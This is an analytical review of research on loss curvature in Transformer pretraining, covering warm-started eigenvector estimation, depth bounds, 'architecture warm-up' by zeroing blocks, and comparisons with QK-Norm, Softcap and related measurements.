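In the example, the Hessian changes by 0.2 and the gap is 2, so the eigenvector can turn by at most 0.1 radians. It actually turns by 0.05 radians. The published proof starts from an inequality with an extra factor of 2 and drops the factor without explanation, but the bound is correct as stated because the gap is at least γ at both steps.

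The second theorem limits the error after t products. If y is the current vector, rescaled to length 1, and λ₁ and ρ belong to the new Hessian, the printed version is

0 ≤ λ₁ − yᵀHy ≤ (1 − ρ) λ₁ ρ²ᵗ tan² ε

The factor (1 − ρ)λ₁, which equals λ₁ − λ₂, is right for two weights but too small in general. The proof treats every lower eigenvalue as if it were λ₂, but a component along the eigenvector of a much smaller eigenvalue lowers the Rayleigh quotient by more. The bound holds with λ₁ − λ_min instead, where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue. The method still looks good with this correction. If no eigenvalue is negative, ρ = 0.9 and the angle is 0.1 radians, the old eigenvector's Rayleigh quotient is within about 1% of λ₁, and five products bring the error below 0.4%.

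The theorem also estimates how many products the method saves compared with a random start:

[½ ln d − ln((L_H/γ) ‖wₖ₊₁ − wₖ‖)] / ln(1/ρ)

With a billion weights, ρ = 0.9 and a bound of 0.1 on the angle, the saving is about 120 products.

The theorem's weak point is its assumption of a gap between the top two eigenvalues. When they cross, the gap is zero and the theorem gives no limit on the angle. The old top eigenvector then becomes the second one. Its Rayleigh quotient is still close to λ₁ at the crossing, but if the new top eigenvalue rises quickly, the program has to build up the new direction from a component that may be tiny. This is a problem because engineers most want to detect sudden surges in curvature.

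Like ordinary power iteration, the method can find a large negative eigenvalue, so an engineer should check the sign of the Rayleigh quotient.

For Adam, the program applies the same procedure to the rescaled Hessian P^(−1/2)HP^(−1/2). Before the first product at each training step, it multiplies the old eigenvector by √(Pₖ₊₁/Pₖ) so the vector still represents the same direction in the original weights.

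### The test against an exact Hessian

Ramasinghe and colleagues checked both claims on a 4-layer Transformer small enough for them to compute the exact Hessian at every training step. The top eigenvector usually turned by less than 0.1 radians (5.7 degrees) between steps, with a few larger jumps. Over five random seeds, starting from the old eigenvector gave accurate estimates after about five products, while starting from a random vector gave larger errors even after 20, and occasionally very large ones.

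The test supports the method for a small network. Based on the √d in the formula, the advantage over a random start should grow with the number of weights, but nobody can compute an exact Hessian for a billion weights to confirm the method's accuracy at that size.

Five Hessian-vector products take about as much computation as ten gradients, so measuring curvature at every step on the full training batch would multiply the computation for training by roughly eleven. Measuring every hundredth step would add about 10%, but the eigenvector would have more time to drift between measurements. Ramasinghe and colleagues describe five products as an order of magnitude fewer than existing methods need, and cite *HessFormer* (2025). But HessFormer used only ten Lanczos steps, because rounding error produced ghost eigenvalues beyond that point. The comparison is also loose because HessFormer estimates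 the whole distribution of eigenvalues for a finished model, and its largest example had 70 billion weights.

### Curvature at three depths

For their main measurement, Ramasinghe and colleagues trained Llama-style Transformers with 8, 16 and 32 layers (640 million, 1 billion and 3 billion weights) on FineWeb with AdamW, raising the learning rate to 0.008 over 2,000 steps. In the 8-layer model, curvature stayed low and steady, and training went smoothly. In the 16-layer and 32-layer models, both the ordinary and the preconditioned sharpness spiked during warmup, and training diverged.

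At a rate of 0.008, the threshold 38/η is 4,750. Weight decay hardly changes this number. Kalra and colleagues derived the threshold for AdamW with decay strength δ as

(2/η − δ)(1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁)

A decay of 0.01, as in these runs, lowers the threshold by only 0.19.

Ramasinghe and colleagues write that the deeper models crossed the stability boundary, but the plots from this experiment cannot confirm it because they show normalized curvature, which has no fixed relation to the boundary value of 4,750. The plots show when the curvature surged and that the surges came with the failures, but not which came first. High curvature can make the loss diverge, but weights that are already diverging can also reach sharper regions.

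The spikes came during warmup, so measuring the starting weights would not have revealed them. Ramasinghe and colleagues therefore argue that tracking the preconditioned sharpness is more informative than measuring it at initialization.

Close-ups of the training runs show that Adam partly counteracts such surges by raising v̂, but slowly. With β₂ = 0.999, if every gradient suddenly becomes ten times as large, √v rises by only 5% after one step and 41% after ten. The preconditioner P also rescales each weight separately, so it cannot flatten a sharp direction that mixes many weights without affecting other directions.

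### Why the depth bound is only an upper bound

The theoretical argument for curvature growing with depth starts from the residual connections. Each block computes x + B(x), so if the derivative of B has norm b, the block stretches a small change in its input by a factor of at most 1 + b. With L blocks, the total stretch is at most e^(Lb). The curvature bound contains the square of this number, so for b = 0.1, going from 8 to 32 blocks raises the bound about 120-fold.

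The actual stretch can be much smaller than the bound. If each of 32 blocks acts on a single number and the derivatives of B alternate between 0.1 and −0.1, the total stretch is (1.1 × 0.9)¹⁶, or about 0.85, while the bound is 24.5. Ramasinghe and colleagues acknowledge that their bound does not prove that curvature must rise with depth, and that residual connections and normalization can keep curvature lower.

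The bound also applies only to the Gauss–Newton part of the Hessian, although the paper states it for the whole matrix. In the one-weight network at w = 2, the bound is 16 but the curvature of the full Hessian is 22.

The depth experiment is therefore the stronger evidence, but it used a single learning rate for all three models, and earlier work had found that the best rate depends on depth. *Tensor Programs VI* (2023) showed that the best rate shifts as networks get deeper under standard parameterization, but stays about the same under Depth-μP, a version of μP that also adjusts for depth. For Transformers, *Hyperparameter Transfer Laws for Non-Recurrent Multi-Path Neural Networks* (2026) uses the size of the first update to derive a rate proportional to depth to the power −3/2, so a 32-layer model should use an eighth of the rate of an 8-layer model. An engineer who knew this rule would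 expect the deeper models to fail first at 0.008 without measuring curvature.

### Architecture warm-up

Ramasinghe and colleagues concluded that a network should be shallow during learning-rate warmup, because the threshold 38/η falls as the learning rate rises. In their method, architecture warm-up, half of the blocks do nothing until learning-rate warmup ends. These blocks then become active in four groups, 500 steps apart. A 16-layer model, for example, starts with eight active layers and adds two at a time.

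Ramasinghe and colleagues switch a block off by setting all its weights to zero, except those of the normalization layers, so that x + B(x) is just x. They also exclude the block from the optimizer until its release. Zeroing only the two matrices that write the block's results back into the main path would also switch it off, but they argue against this because the other weights would keep their random starting values. The first small update to the output matrices would then connect those random computations to the rest of the network, and the curvature might jump.

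The timing matters less than the threshold argument suggests. Training on 25 billion tokens with the default batch takes about 24,000 steps. Under the default linear decay, the learning rate has fallen by only 7% when the last group joins at step 3,500, so the threshold has risen by about the same amount. Ramasinghe and colleagues also released all the blocks at once at the peak learning rate, when the threshold is lowest, and got similar results. They attribute this to the zero starting weights, which let the new blocks' curvature grow gradually.

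### How a block of zeros could learn

This explanation is incomplete because a block whose weights are all zero receives no gradient. For example, a block with one unit and two weights computes x + bax. The gradient for b is proportional to a, and the gradient for a is proportional to b, so if both start at zero, neither changes during training. Fixup avoids this by setting only b to zero, so b still receives a gradient because a is nonzero.

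The same thing happens in a Transformer block. The gradient for the output matrices is proportional to their input activations, which are zero because the earlier matrices are zero. The gradient for the earlier matrices is zero because it passes back through the output matrices, which are zero too. AdamW therefore computes an update of zero, and weight decay leaves the weights at zero.

In *Scaling depth capacity via zero/one-layer model expansion*, Bu (2025) compared several ways to add layers to a language model during training and rejected all-zero layers for this reason. Ramasinghe and colleagues write that the released weights "move away from zero" but do not explain how. Their code may add small random values at release or leave one matrix nonzero. If it does neither, the released blocks never trained, and the 16-layer model was effectively an 8-layer model throughout.

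An 8-layer model trained stably at a learning rate of 0.008 in the depth experiment, and a model whose extra blocks never train would be insensitive to their release schedule. Both results therefore fit this possibility as well as the published explanation. Comparing the final loss with that of an 8-layer model or inspecting the released weights would help settle the question, but the paper's tables include only 16-layer models.

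Bu's results show that adding layers late can work when the new layers are able to learn. One language model started with at most one Transformer layer and grew to 60 layers and 7 billion weights after 80% of training. It finished within 0.2% of the validation loss of a model that had all 60 layers from the start, and used about 80% less computation. Bu gave the new layers random weights or copies of the existing layer's weights. The loss spiked when Bu added the layers but recovered.

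### Comparisons with other methods

Ramasinghe and colleagues compared architecture warm-up with three methods that limit attention scores, which determine how strongly one token draws on another. The scores come from multiplying "query" and "key" vectors. QK-Norm normalizes these vectors, QK-Clip limits their size, and Softcap smoothly limits large scores. The table gives validation perplexity on three collections of text for 16-layer models with a billion weights and a peak learning rate of 0.008. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the cross-entropy loss, so lower is better.

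| Method | FineWeb | DCLM | OLMo-Mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stabilization | diverged | 165.6 | diverged |
| QK-Norm | 49.9 | 61.6 | diverged |
| QK-Clip | diverged | diverged | diverged |
| Softcap | 51.4 | 43.4 | diverged |
| Architecture warm-up | 25.0 | 22.6 | 18.5 |

The margin on FineWeb is large, with perplexities of 25.0 and 49.9 corresponding to losses of 3.22 and 3.91. But the learning rate was 20 times the 0.0004 that Ramasinghe and colleagues describe as usual for such models. They chose the high rate to test the methods under a low stability threshold. The results show that architecture warm-up allows training at rates where the other methods fail or do badly, but not that it produces a better model than a rival method trained at its own best rate.

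A longer FineWeb run, on 25 billion tokens, gave perplexities of 18.35 for architecture warm-up, 20.28 for QK-Norm and 32.44 for Softcap. The loss gap between the first two was 0.10, down from 0.69 in the shorter run, so longer training removed much of warm-up's early advantage.

The test at the usual rate is more relevant to practice. The baseline was a 16-layer model with a peak rate of 0.0004, a 2,000-step learning-rate warmup and cosine decay. The other model used architecture warm-up instead of learning-rate warmup but was otherwise the same. Its loss fell about as fast as the baseline's, and training was more stable. This is some evidence that the released blocks did train, although the loss difference between 8 and 16 layers might be too small to see on a plotted curve.

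The result suggests that limiting depth can replace a low starting learning rate. The evidence is a single comparison on one dataset, and no run omitted both kinds of warmup, so the baseline might not have needed warmup at a learning rate of 0.0004.

### Other measurements in language models

Kalra and colleagues measured curvature without Hessian-vector products. They adapted the forward-pass search for the critical learning rate that Kalra and Barkeshli had used for warmup, and took 2 divided by that rate as the curvature. Each measurement needs five or six forward passes. They first checked this measure against the preconditioned sharpness in a model with about 100 million weights, trained with AdamW. The preconditioned sharpness fell during warmup, stayed at the threshold while the learning rate was constant, and rose when the rate decayed. The forward-pass measure followed the same pattern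 but hovered below the threshold, because it averages over sharp and flat directions.

Kalra and colleagues then applied it to saved checkpoints of OLMo-2, an open language model with 7 billion weights. The curvature fell quickly early in training and then rose for the rest of it, as expected at the edge of stability when the learning rate keeps decaying. The absolute values are less reliable because the team lacked the original optimizer's running averages and had to rebuild them over 100 steps, and because their batches were about 60 times smaller than those used in training.

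Granziol and Juarev tested whether each layer's curvature can be treated separately, as many approximations assume. In a 600-million-weight model, they multiplied the Hessian by a random vector, then repeated the product with the vector's entries set to zero for all but one layer. That layer's part of the result would be the same both times if layers did not interact, but it differed by 94% on average. Adding a layer therefore changes the curvature through its interactions with all the others. The test used random directions, though, and the sharpest directions may behave differently.

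For Muon, *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* reports measurements on models with up to a billion weights. The expected change in loss over one step is proportional to

s − 2c/η

Here s measures curvature along the update, and c is the share of the first-order decrease in loss that remains after batch noise. In practice s stayed close to 2c/η, so a typical step left the expected loss almost unchanged, yet the loss fell over longer stretches. Partway through training a 130-million-weight model, the researchers doubled the learning rate. The expected change in loss per step became positive, then returned to about zero within 1,000 steps. After the final learning-rate decay, this run had a lower validation loss than runs that kept or halved the rate. The largest useful rate can therefore be higher than the rate at which a single step starts to raise the loss.

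Cai and colleagues tested how close language models train to a stability limit, but they varied only the learning rate, so they could not tell whether curvature or batch noise set the limit. Meterez and colleagues also varied the batch size and found that noise set the limit at small and medium batch sizes, while curvature set it at large ones. For small batches, even a perfect measurement of the preconditioned sharpness would therefore give too high a learning rate.

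Meterez and colleagues also measured how long a quadratic model of the loss stays accurate. At ten points in the training of their 150-million-weight model, they replaced the loss with a quadratic approximation built from the Gauss–Newton matrix and continued training on the approximation. Near the end of training, it predicted the fall in the true loss to within 10% for about 6% to 10% of the whole run. At the first checkpoint, at the end of warmup, it stayed that accurate for at most 0.3% of the run.
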